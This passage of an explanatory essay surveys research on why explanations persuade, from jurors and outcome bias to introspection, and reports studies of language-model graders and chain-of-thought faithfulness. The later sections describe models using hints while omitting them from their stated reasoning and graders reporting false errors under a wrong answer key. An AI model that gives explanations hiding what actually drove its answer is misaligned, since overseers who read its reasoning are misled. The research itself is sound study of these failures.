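Irrelevant language from other sciences can have a similar effect. In *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) describe their earlier experiment in six fields, in which they added irrelevant language from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in a biological explanation. People rated these explanations more highly across the sciences, although the effect was somewhat stronger for neuroscience added to psychology. In another researcher's experiment, meaningless mathematics improved people's opinion of research summaries.

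This too could be a good habit misapplied. Scientists often explain something by describing its parts, such as a gas's pressure by the motion of its molecules. In the 2018 study, 82 people chose methods for investigating various questions. They mostly picked methods from the field in question or the next more basic one, and the team judged their sense of how the sciences fit together to be fairly accurate. They knew roughly where to look for an explanation, but people find it harder to tell whether a sentence about neurons or molecules actually explains something.

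*Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* reports, from a study of 322 people, that extra length also makes explanations more satisfying. Adding neuroscience makes an explanation longer, but Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length did not account for the whole effect of the added neuroscience.

People can be satisfied by an explanation that only puts a label on what they asked about. If someone asks why a friend can't sleep and hears that the friend has insomnia, the answer may sound like a diagnosis, but "insomnia" only means having trouble sleeping. *Tautological formal explanations*, a study with Russian and Chilean participants, compared answers like this with openly circular ones and with proper explanations. Participants found the labelled answers more satisfying than the openly circular ones, but less satisfying than the proper explanations.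 The study found no sign that people who could define the label were harder to fool, but it was too small to rule that out.

Labels can be useful when they point to further information. A doctor who names a disease may be telling the patient that others have had the same symptoms, that the cause is known, or that a treatment exists. But it is a mistake to treat the name itself as the cause.

### Jurors and expert witnesses

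A juror who finds an expert's explanation satisfying might give it more weight in the verdict. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, tested this in three studies with 1,853 mock jurors. All of them read about a murder trial, based on a real case, in which an expert testified that DNA on the victim's car door belonged to the defendant.

In all three studies, jurors who found the explanation more satisfying were more likely to vote guilty. Each extra point on a seven-point satisfaction scale multiplied the odds of a guilty vote by 1.88, 1.53 and 1.44. For a juror with an otherwise even chance of voting guilty, one extra point corresponds to a 65% chance in the first study and a 59% chance in the third. Jurors thought that an expert with a doctorate knew more than one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no significant effect on their verdicts.

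These correlations don't show that satisfaction changed anyone's vote. The jurors gave their verdict before they rated the explanation, so those who had just voted guilty may have viewed the testimony more favorably because it supported their verdict.

The third study, with 738 people, therefore varied the explanation itself. Both versions gave the same conclusion and the same basis for it, at almost the same length. The expert spoke clearly and confidently in one version, but hesitated, spoke more casually and kept saying "like" in the other. Jurors who read the clearer version found it only slightly more satisfying (6.06 compared with 5.67), and they also thought the expert knew more.

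The clearer version had no significant overall effect on verdicts, but Gittings and colleagues found an indirect one. Clearer testimony made the expert seem more knowledgeable, and jurors who thought the expert more knowledgeable voted guilty more often. However, the link between how knowledgeable the expert seemed and guilty votes is again only a correlation. Gittings and colleagues suggest that a bigger difference between the two versions would have affected the verdicts, which is plausible but untested.

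The study shows that delivery can change how much people think an expert knows, even when the evidence is the same. Neither version was wrong, so the study didn't test whether a fluent expert could persuade jurors of a false conclusion. To judge the evidence, a juror could try restating the expert's reasoning in their own words and checking for missing steps.

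## How knowing the answer distorts judgement of the reasoning

The mock jurors gave their verdict before they rated the expert's explanation, so the verdict may have affected the rating. Researchers have tested this kind of influence more directly by keeping the reasoning the same and varying how a decision turned out, whether a conclusion was believable, or whether an answer matched an answer key. Both people and language models judged the same reasoning differently after these changes.

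### Good decisions that turn out badly

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to judge a series of medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

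The students were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind each decision, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave the physician 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information and took the same risk both times. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey asked eight students who had rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight wrongly thought afterwards that they had ignored the outcomes.

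It can be reasonable to consider an outcome when judging a decision, because the outcome can be evidence of how the decision was made. Suppose half of a hospital's physicians choose patients for an operation carefully, and 8% of their patients die, while the other half choose carelessly, and 24% of theirs die. If we know only that a patient died, the chance that the physician was careless rises from 50% to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.08), or 75%. If the patient lived, it falls to 45%. Baron and Hershey agree that someone who knows only the outcome can reasonably suspect a bad decision after a disaster. But their students already knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the man's death.

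People can also properly use outcomes to learn about the odds, and one of the experiments contrasted this use with the bias. In it, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the classmate drew a red card. One was an ordinary deck with 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the mixture in the other. In two versions, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one.

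If every mixture was equally likely to begin with, drawing a red card and putting it back raised the chance of another red from that deck to about two thirds, so the classmate should have stayed after a red card and switched after a black one. The classmate who lost had therefore chosen better than the one who won. Yet when the classmate won both times, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let them choose again and only one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

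Baron and Hershey suggest that people overapply a generally useful rule, that bad results come from bad decisions. An outcome may also draw attention to the arguments on one side, as when a death on the operating table brings the 8% risk to mind. They asked students how important various considerations were. The answers supported the second explanation for physicians' decisions to operate but not for patients' decisions, so it can explain only part of the bias.

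Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect size d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large.

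Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely should not. They too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 compared with 0.96, a d of 0.64), but with so few people the true d could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Some of the others may have taken a "correct" decision to mean one that turned out well, in which case they were using the word differently, not making a mistake. Aiyer and colleagues also had no version without an outcome, so we can't tell whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

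A correct answer, like the good outcome of a decision, is useful evidence about the quality of a solution that nobody has read, but it should not affect the judgement of a reader who can check every step. Unlike a bad outcome, which can easily follow a good decision, a wrong answer is always evidence against the deductive reasoning that led to it.

### Believable conclusions

People often judge an argument when they already believe or disbelieve its conclusion. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, studied this with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One of them was:

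No addictive things are inexpensive.
Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which would still hold if the only addictive things in the world were expensive cigarettes. The premises instead imply that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. If we swap "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises, the believable conclusion follows and the unbelievable one doesn't. Evans and colleagues could therefore test all four combinations of validity and believability with almost the same words. They told people to assume that the premises were true and asked whether the conclusion followed.

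| How often people accepted the conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, participants accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions were valid. Evans and colleagues strengthened the instructions for the third experiment, telling participants to say yes only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Participants still accepted two thirds of the invalid but believable conclusions.

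Participants who thought aloud started from a premise and worked towards the conclusion on about a quarter of the problems. They accepted 54% of the invalid but believable conclusions when they did this, compared with 73% when they mentioned only the conclusion. Starting from the premises may help, though people may also have done it mainly on problems they found easier to follow.

### Readier to agree, or worse at reasoning?

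Believing the conclusion affected people's judgement of invalid arguments more than valid ones. In the second experiment, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 53 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 24 for valid ones. This could mean that people reason less well when they believe the conclusion, or only that they are more willing to say "valid".

Three measures help separate these possibilities, and researchers also use them for AI graders. Recall is the share of flawed items that a judge catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the judge marks as flawed. A judge who calls everything flawed has perfect recall and a false alarm rate of 100%, so neither number means much alone. Balanced accuracy combines them by averaging recall with the share of sound items that the judge passes, so guessing gives 50%.

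When the conclusion was believable in Evans's first experiment, people rejected 8% of the invalid arguments and accepted 92% of the valid ones, a balanced accuracy of 50%. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they rejected 92% of the invalid arguments and accepted 46% of the valid ones, a balanced accuracy of 69%. The gap was similar in the other two experiments. People seem to reason better when they don't believe the conclusion.

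Evans and colleagues considered several reasons for the pattern. People might accept a conclusion they believe without checking it, but examine the logic when they don't believe it. The recordings only weakly supported this, since people were almost as likely to mention the premises when the conclusion was believable as when it wasn't. People might also misunderstand what "follows" requires. The premises about cigarettes don't rule out the invalid conclusion, so someone may judge it by whether they believe it. The materials may also have contributed, because people found the true conclusions very believable but the false ones only mildly unbelievable.

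Measurement is also a problem, because balanced accuracy can fall when a person becomes readier to call arguments valid, even if they can tell valid arguments from invalid ones as well as before. In signal detection theory, which *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* describes, a person calls an argument valid if it seems stronger than some threshold. Suppose that valid arguments seem stronger than invalid ones by one standard deviation on average, and that the strengths in each group follow a bell curve. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, a person accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, so balanced accuracy is 69%. If the person lowers the threshold by one and a half standard deviations, they accept 98% of valid arguments and 84% of invalid ones, and balanced accuracy falls to 57%.

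This simple version doesn't fully account for Evans's results. In the second experiment, valid and invalid arguments come out about 1.4 standard deviations apart when the conclusion is unbelievable, but only 0.7 apart when it is believable. However, the calculation assumes that valid and invalid arguments vary equally in strength, which may be false. Researchers test this assumption by asking people how confident they are in each verdict, which shows what they would have accepted with a higher or lower threshold.

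Dube, Rotello and Heit took this approach in 2010 and found that believability changed only people's readiness to say "valid". Trippas's doctoral thesis, *Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (2013), reports evidence that reasoning sometimes changes too, depending on people's cognitive ability and style. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2018), Trippas, Kellen and colleagues reanalysed confidence ratings from 993 people in 22 studies and concluded that the older experiments did not need to be extensively repeated with such ratings.

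Another way to remove the threshold is to show people two syllogisms and ask which one is valid. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports no evidence of belief bias in the first two experiments that used this method. So a large part of the bias is probably a greater readiness to accept believable conclusions, with some effect on the reasoning itself when the problem is hard. If so, readers judging an argument for something they already believe may do better to compare it with another argument for the same conclusion than to ask whether it seems good enough.

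### Correct answers with damaged reasoning

Language models now grade a great deal of reasoning, and they can often work out the answer themselves. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether this interferes with the models' grading. They made 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems by damaging the reasoning in sound solutions while keeping the correct answer.

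| Damage | What the team did | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Deleted a fact from the question, so that the solution relies on information nobody gave | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in a random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Removed an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a language model replace the working with confident, empty assertions | 256 |

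Graders gave each solution a mark from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Sun and colleagues counted a damaged solution as caught if it scored below 3. As controls, the graders also marked sound solutions with correct answers and flawed solutions with wrong answers, and solved the original problems themselves.

On the controls, nine reasoning models each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They caught a much smaller share of the flawed solutions with correct answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, caught 25.2% of these, and GPT-5 caught 51.6%. Newer models did better. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5 caught the most, at 83.4%.

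A language model had written the flawed solutions with wrong answers, so graders might have recognised its style instead of finding the mistakes. Sun and colleagues had it write 240 more of these solutions in the style of the originals. The five models they retested still caught between 89% and almost 100% of them.

They also tested 195 American adults on the school problems. The adults solved 80.8% of them and caught 74.5% of the damaged solutions with correct answers, a gap of only 6.3 points. The adults caught a larger share of these solutions than most of the models did, but they also marked down 17% of the sound solutions. Their balanced accuracy was therefore about 79%, compared with at most 61% for o1 and at least 87% for Fable 5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they also had to grade competition problems, on which they did worse.

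A better measure of how far a correct answer hides flaws is how much recall drops when flawed solutions have correct answers instead of wrong ones. Recall dropped by about 6 points for people, from 80.3% to 74.5%, and by at least 14 points for every model. The correct answers may not explain the whole drop, because the solutions with wrong answers contained other kinds of mistake, such as bad arithmetic, which may be easier to spot.

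The graders' notes suggest how they went wrong. Some solved the problem first, saw that the answers matched, and gave the steps little attention. Others noted something odd but excused it. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. The damaged solution goes straight from 40 miles left after the first stop to 25 miles between the stops, without mentioning the 15. DeepSeek R1 noted the gap but assumed the student had done the subtraction mentally, and gave full marks.

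Another example is less clear. The problem has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution uses an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but it also includes the statement that 20 is the number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. But the grade had some justification, because that statement is a valid check that 20 trucks and 40 cars fit the question.

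### Swapping the answer inside the model

To test whether the correct answer made graders pass bad solutions, Sun and colleagues changed the graders' internal representation of that answer. A language model represents each piece of text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Researchers can record and replace these numbers in models that developers have published, so the team used four such models.

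They began with flawed solutions that a model had judged correct. They added 1 to each final answer, gave the model the altered version, and recorded its activations at the answer. Then they gave the model the original solution again, but replaced its activations at the answer with the recorded ones. The text still contained the correct answer, but the model processed it as though it were wrong. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from correct to incorrect.

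| Model | Wrong answer written in the text | Activations replaced in every layer | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The verdicts depended on the answer, and replacing its activations had nearly the same effect as rewriting it. But a wrong answer is a good reason to reject any solution, so a changed verdict doesn't mean that the grader had detected the flaw in the reasoning. In one of the team's examples, GPT-oss-20B had passed a page of empty jargon about an algebra problem. After the swap, it rejected the page because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, without mentioning the jargon. The experiment shows that a correct answer leads graders to accept bad solutions, but not that they would read the steps more carefully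 without it.

### Flawed reasoning or poor presentation?

Half of the damage arguably isn't bad reasoning. In one shuffled solution, the first line says that Jake watched 22 + 11 = 33 hours of a show from Monday to Thursday, and later lines explain where the 22 and 11 come from. GPT-5.4 wrote that the order was "not ideal" but that the solution had no real logical flaw, and gave it full marks. Many teachers would agree, since every statement is true and follows from something else on the page.

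Sun and colleagues can answer that they told the graders how to mark. Their marking guide included an example solution with its steps out of order, scored 1 out of 3. A model that gave such work full marks had failed to follow the guide, even if the guide was too strict. This reply is weaker for skipped steps. The guide mentioned "logical leaps", but none of its six examples illustrated one, and the adults using the same guide did little better than chance on solutions with skipped steps. For the swapping experiments, the team used a shorter prompt with instructions to reject gaps, invalid steps and invented premises, but no mention of order.

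We can check how much of the result depends on the disputed cases, because the team reports recall for each kind of damage in three of the models whose activations it studied.

| Model | Circular reasoning | Missing premises | Shuffled reasoning | Missing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 93.7% | 68.2% | 22.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.3% | 63.0% | 17.2% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100.0% | 73.2% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

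GPT-oss-20B caught 56% of flawed solutions on average across the four kinds, but 81% if we count only circular reasoning and missing premises. For Qwen3-4B, leaving out the disputed kinds raises the average from 46% to 76%. The objection therefore explains a large part of the low scores, but not all of it, since these models still accepted more than a quarter of the solutions that relied on facts missing from the question.

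Sun and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's activations whether a solution was sound. The probe identified 84% of GPT-oss-20B's shuffled solutions as flawed, although the model marked down only 23%. They infer that the model detected the disorder but accepted the solutions because their answers were correct. But it might equally have detected the disorder and treated it as harmless, as GPT-5.4 did. Swapping the answer changed verdicts about equally often for every kind of damage, but this can't show which explanation is right, because a wrong answer is enough to reject a solution whatever the order of its steps.

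### Grading with an answer key

A more informative study would use problems that graders can't easily solve, give graders the answer only some of the time, and count only false statements as errors. Yeadon and colleagues did this with their 237 physics solutions, so the objection about presentation doesn't apply. The models had also made the mistakes on their own.

Eight language models looked for the first false step in each solution under several conditions. In one, they saw only the question and the solution. In another, they also saw the answer from the answer key, with a warning that it might be wrong. In a third, they saw the answer and were told it was correct, but also that a solution with the correct answer could still contain a false step. In another, they judged the solution without the answer, then saw the answer, again described as correct, and could revise their verdict. To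 control for the effect of being asked twice, the team sometimes asked them to reconsider without giving them the answer.

Graders' accuracy varied widely when they were not given the answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 97% of the flawed solutions but also 92% of the sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was only 52.5%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 84.4%.

The average for all eight rose from 63.7% without the answer to 71.2% with an unverified answer and 79.6% with a certified one. Nearly all of the improvement in recall came from solutions with wrong answers, where recall rose by 29.9 points, so the higher average doesn't show that the reasoning was checked better. For the 24 solutions that had a correct answer and a false step, average recall fell by 8.3 points. That gives no sign of improvement, but with so few solutions it doesn't prove harm, since the true change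 could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.

A program that checked only final answers would have done better than the graders' average, with a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. It would have passed all 130 sound solutions and caught 83 of the 107 flawed ones (77.6%), but missed the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers.

Most of those 24 contained fairly minor errors. In eight, the error came in an exploratory passage or the model later corrected it. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a calculation slip that didn't affect what the question asked for. The argument for the answer failed in only two. In one of these, the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a violin has a mute on its bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. A grader that passes a solution with a false side remark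 has missed an error but hasn't badly misjudged the argument, so we can't learn much from these results about how graders handle seriously bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

The team's strongest evidence comes from giving graders a false answer key. Seven of the graders reread 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, but this time the prompt listed each solution's wrong answer as the correct one. The graders flagged these solutions 65.9 points less often than with the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than with no answer. The solutions hadn't changed, so unlike in Sun's experiment, the graders weren't reacting to a new mistake in the text.

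A false step is still false when a trusted source confirms the solution's answer, though it is reasonable to be less suspicious of the solution. In 177 cases, a grader working without the answer had pinpointed the first false step. When the prompt presented the solution's wrong answer as correct, the same grader passed the solution in 98 of these cases (55%), compared with only 2 when the prompt gave the true answer. The graders didn't see their earlier verdicts, so they weren't knowingly reversing them, but the false answer key stopped them from reporting errors they were able to find.

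False answer keys also led graders to find errors in good work. When Yeadon and colleagues gave graders 50 sound solutions with wrong answers certified as correct, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 199 cases, a grader objected to a solution that it had passed when given the true answer. In 165 of these, it objected to a step in the middle of the reasoning rather than to the mismatch between the conclusion and the key. To a reader, this would look like a specific criticism of the physics, even though only the answer key was wrong.

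Better graders were no less likely to be misled by a false answer key. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it saw no answer, but only 19% when the prompt said their wrong answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 27%. False answer keys also occur outside experiments. The team closely reviewed 99 questions from the published physics test it used and judged the official answer to 16 of them wrong or physically defective.

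Graders located errors most often when they judged the reasoning before seeing the certified answer. They named the exact first false step in 41.8% of flawed solutions this way, compared with 37.9% when they had the certified answer from the start and 26.1% without it. But seeing the answer also made them withdraw some correct objections to solutions with correct answers, more often than when they were merely asked to think again. This is a reason to keep a grader's first verdict as well as its revised one.

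## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The graders with a false answer key criticised the physics of sound solutions, although the key was what had changed their verdict. People can be just as wrong about what led them to a choice. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied this by changing something that influences a choice and then asking people why they made it.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

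Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

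In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Nisbett and Wilson expected "ocean" and "moon" to bring Tide to mind. On average, learning a related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

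Those reasons may have been partly true. On these averages, about half of the students who gave the expected word would have given it anyway, and for someone whose mother did use Tide, the word pair may have been only part of the reason. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also admit choosing situations where they expected participants to be wrong, though their own guesses about what would influence participants turned out to be no better than the participants' own.

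People also credited things that had no apparent effect. In a third experiment, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect as those readers reported. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses as an onlooker would, by applying general ideas about what influences people.

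*Telling More Than We Can Know* made many researchers doubt that people can report their own reasons at all. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might correctly report that one pair seemed softest without knowing that its position made it seem so.

### Defending the wrong photograph

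In a 2005 experiment, people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports that people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, and calls this failure to notice "choice blindness". In a later study, 80 people each saw 15 pairs, three of them with a swap, and noticed 27.5% of the swaps.

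People who missed a swap usually had no trouble explaining a choice they hadn't made. One person praised the rejected face for its big eyes and shapely mouth. Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped photographs with 228 explanations of real choices, and found very few differences in the words people used. Some people in the 2005 experiment cited features that only the swapped-in face had, as *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* notes, so those features cannot be why they chose the other face.

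People may still have given their real reasons for the choices they actually made. Someone who likes big eyes may have chosen one face for its eyes and then, when handed the other, found something to like in its eyes too. The similarity between the two sets of explanations shows only that we can't tell a real reason from an invented one by how it sounds.

People will also defend moral opinions they did not express. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of the participants' answers after they had filled it in. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answer.

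But people who miss a change to their answer don't necessarily adopt the altered answer. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale and then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. People missed nearly 41% of the changes. When they later learned that some ratings had been altered and tried to recall the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of cases.

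### Asking while people are still thinking

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the sceptical experimenters asked the wrong questions at the wrong time. They argue that people can report what they are attending to at the time, but that reports go wrong when people have to recall their thoughts later, or when they are asked about something they never attended to and can only guess. People probably never attended to the position of the stockings.

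In one experiment, people sorted cards and stated their rule aloud on each trial. In all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would.

Thinking aloud can change how people think. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem, which they solved either silently or while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when students chose between two gambles, and lowered it by 14 points when they added three-digit numbers in their heads. In all four tasks, students who described their thinking just after solving a problem silently forgot some thoughts or invented others. So reports given during a task may be more accurate than later ones, but they describe thinking that the request to report has changed.

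Newer evidence gives more support to reports made afterwards. In the main experiments of Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes such as size or the quality of the plot. They then said how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers worked out from the choices how much it really had. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average correlation between the two was 0.80 and 0.86 in the studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate about that person's reasons, so the choosers were not just inferring their reasons from what they had picked.

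These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes they had listed for people to weigh, but nobody weighs whether a pair of stockings is on the left or the right. People seem to report fairly well on what they were considering and badly on influences they never noticed.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

For language models, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition of a faithful explanation, which must match the model's true reasoning process. A plausible explanation is one that readers find convincing. Big eyes are a plausible reason for choosing a photograph, whether or not the speaker chose it.

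Faithfulness is also separate from soundness. A shopper who said "I chose this pair because it was on the right, and the pair on the right is always the best" would give a faithful explanation with a false premise. The pupil who copied "even" from a neighbour and then wrote a valid argument gave a sound explanation that was unfaithful. For people, this is again the question of the basing relation, because someone can have a good reason for a belief without holding the belief for that reason.

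Researchers sometimes mix up unfaithful explanations and bad reasoning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of test cases for language models, describes two kinds of unfaithful chain of thought. In one, the model constructs the steps to justify an answer it has already settled on. In the other, the steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer. Signs of this second kind include gaps and contradictions. But if a solver's reasoning did have a gap, a written account with the same gap is a faithful account of bad reasoning.

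Nobody can directly read a model's reasoning process and compare it with the reasons it states. Researchers therefore change something and observe the effect, as the psychologists did with the stockings.

### Slipping in a hint

One test is to ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues ran tests like this in 2023 and, according to Zaman and Srivastava, argued that chains of thought are systematically unfaithful.

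Later reasoning models often failed the test too. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives Anthropic's results from April 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, also asked whether the explanations that left out the hint were sound. They tested six models with seven or eight billion parameters on school arithmetic, science and yes-or-no questions, adding the correct answer to the prompt as a guess by the user. For each model, they examined 30 questions that it got wrong without the guess and right with it. Of the 180 explanations, 173 did not mention the guess (90% to 100%, depending on the model), and 87 of those 173 were logically sound (36% to 59%).

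Those 87 explanations are the most troubling kind, because a reader who checked every step would find nothing wrong. The numbers are rough, because one author did all the labelling and the team did not check whether adding uninformative text to the prompt, instead of the guess, would also change the answers. Models sometimes change an answer after any change in wording, and changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right. Some of the 87 may therefore be faithful accounts of how the model solved the problem the second time.

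Zaman and Srivastava object more broadly that an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can include everything that influenced an answer. They tested three models with three to eight billion parameters, and at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. They then generated 128 explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance for Gemma 3 rose to nearly 90% in batches of 16. For the other two models, it stayed below 50%.

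The first figure sounds better than it is. If a model mentions the hint in a share p of its explanations, the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each explanation has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 89%. A user normally reads only one explanation, and would see the professor mentioned about one time in eight. Larger batches made little difference when the hint was hidden in the prompt's formatting or marked the answer with black squares. Perhaps models treat a professor's opinion as more worth mentioning than a black square, much as people leave out the position of stockings when explaining why they chose a pair.

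Zaman and Srivastava also estimated how much of the hint's influence on the answer passed through the written reasoning. Some of it did, even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. So the hint changed the reasoning, which in turn changed the answer, but a reader would still not learn what had pushed the reasoning towards B.

### Changing or deleting the steps

Another test interferes with the written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) cut chains of thought short after each sentence and recorded the model's answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence of ten, the other eight probably did not produce it. Models relied heavily on the text in some cases and ignored it in others, depending on the model and the task.

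Lanham and colleagues warn, though, that an unchanged answer can mislead. Someone who works out 15% of 80 in their head might then write that 10% is 8 and 5% is 4, which makes 12. Crossing out the writing won't change their answer, but it may still describe how they got it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without written reasoning mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief. Unfaithful reasoning was more common where its belief was weak. So an unchanged answer may reflect how sure the model was more than whether its explanation is faithful.

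The same caution applies to a result reported in Quanta Magazine's 2026 essay on AI reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps leading open models wrote when answering mathematics questions had "minimal causal impact" on their answers, and that removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. Some of those steps may have served no purpose, but others may have been checks that found no mistake and so left the answer unchanged.

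If the answer does change, the text mattered, but perhaps not because of its meaning. Quanta describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model's accuracy on a formal reasoning task did not fall. Even a model trained only on correct reasoning sometimes wrote invalid reasoning before a correct solution. These experiments show that written reasoning can help without being true or relevant, but not how often this happens on ordinary questions.

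Whether an explanation counts as faithful can also depend on the test. Zaman and Srivastava took explanations that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In one set of conditions, this changed the answer for 60% of the explanations by Llama 3.2, the smallest model they tested. They also trained models to forget single steps of an explanation. For Llama 3.2, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. Gemma 3 did comparatively well on the first of these tests and badly on the second. A figure for how many explanations are "unfaithful" therefore means little unless we know which test was used.

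### Asking the question both ways round

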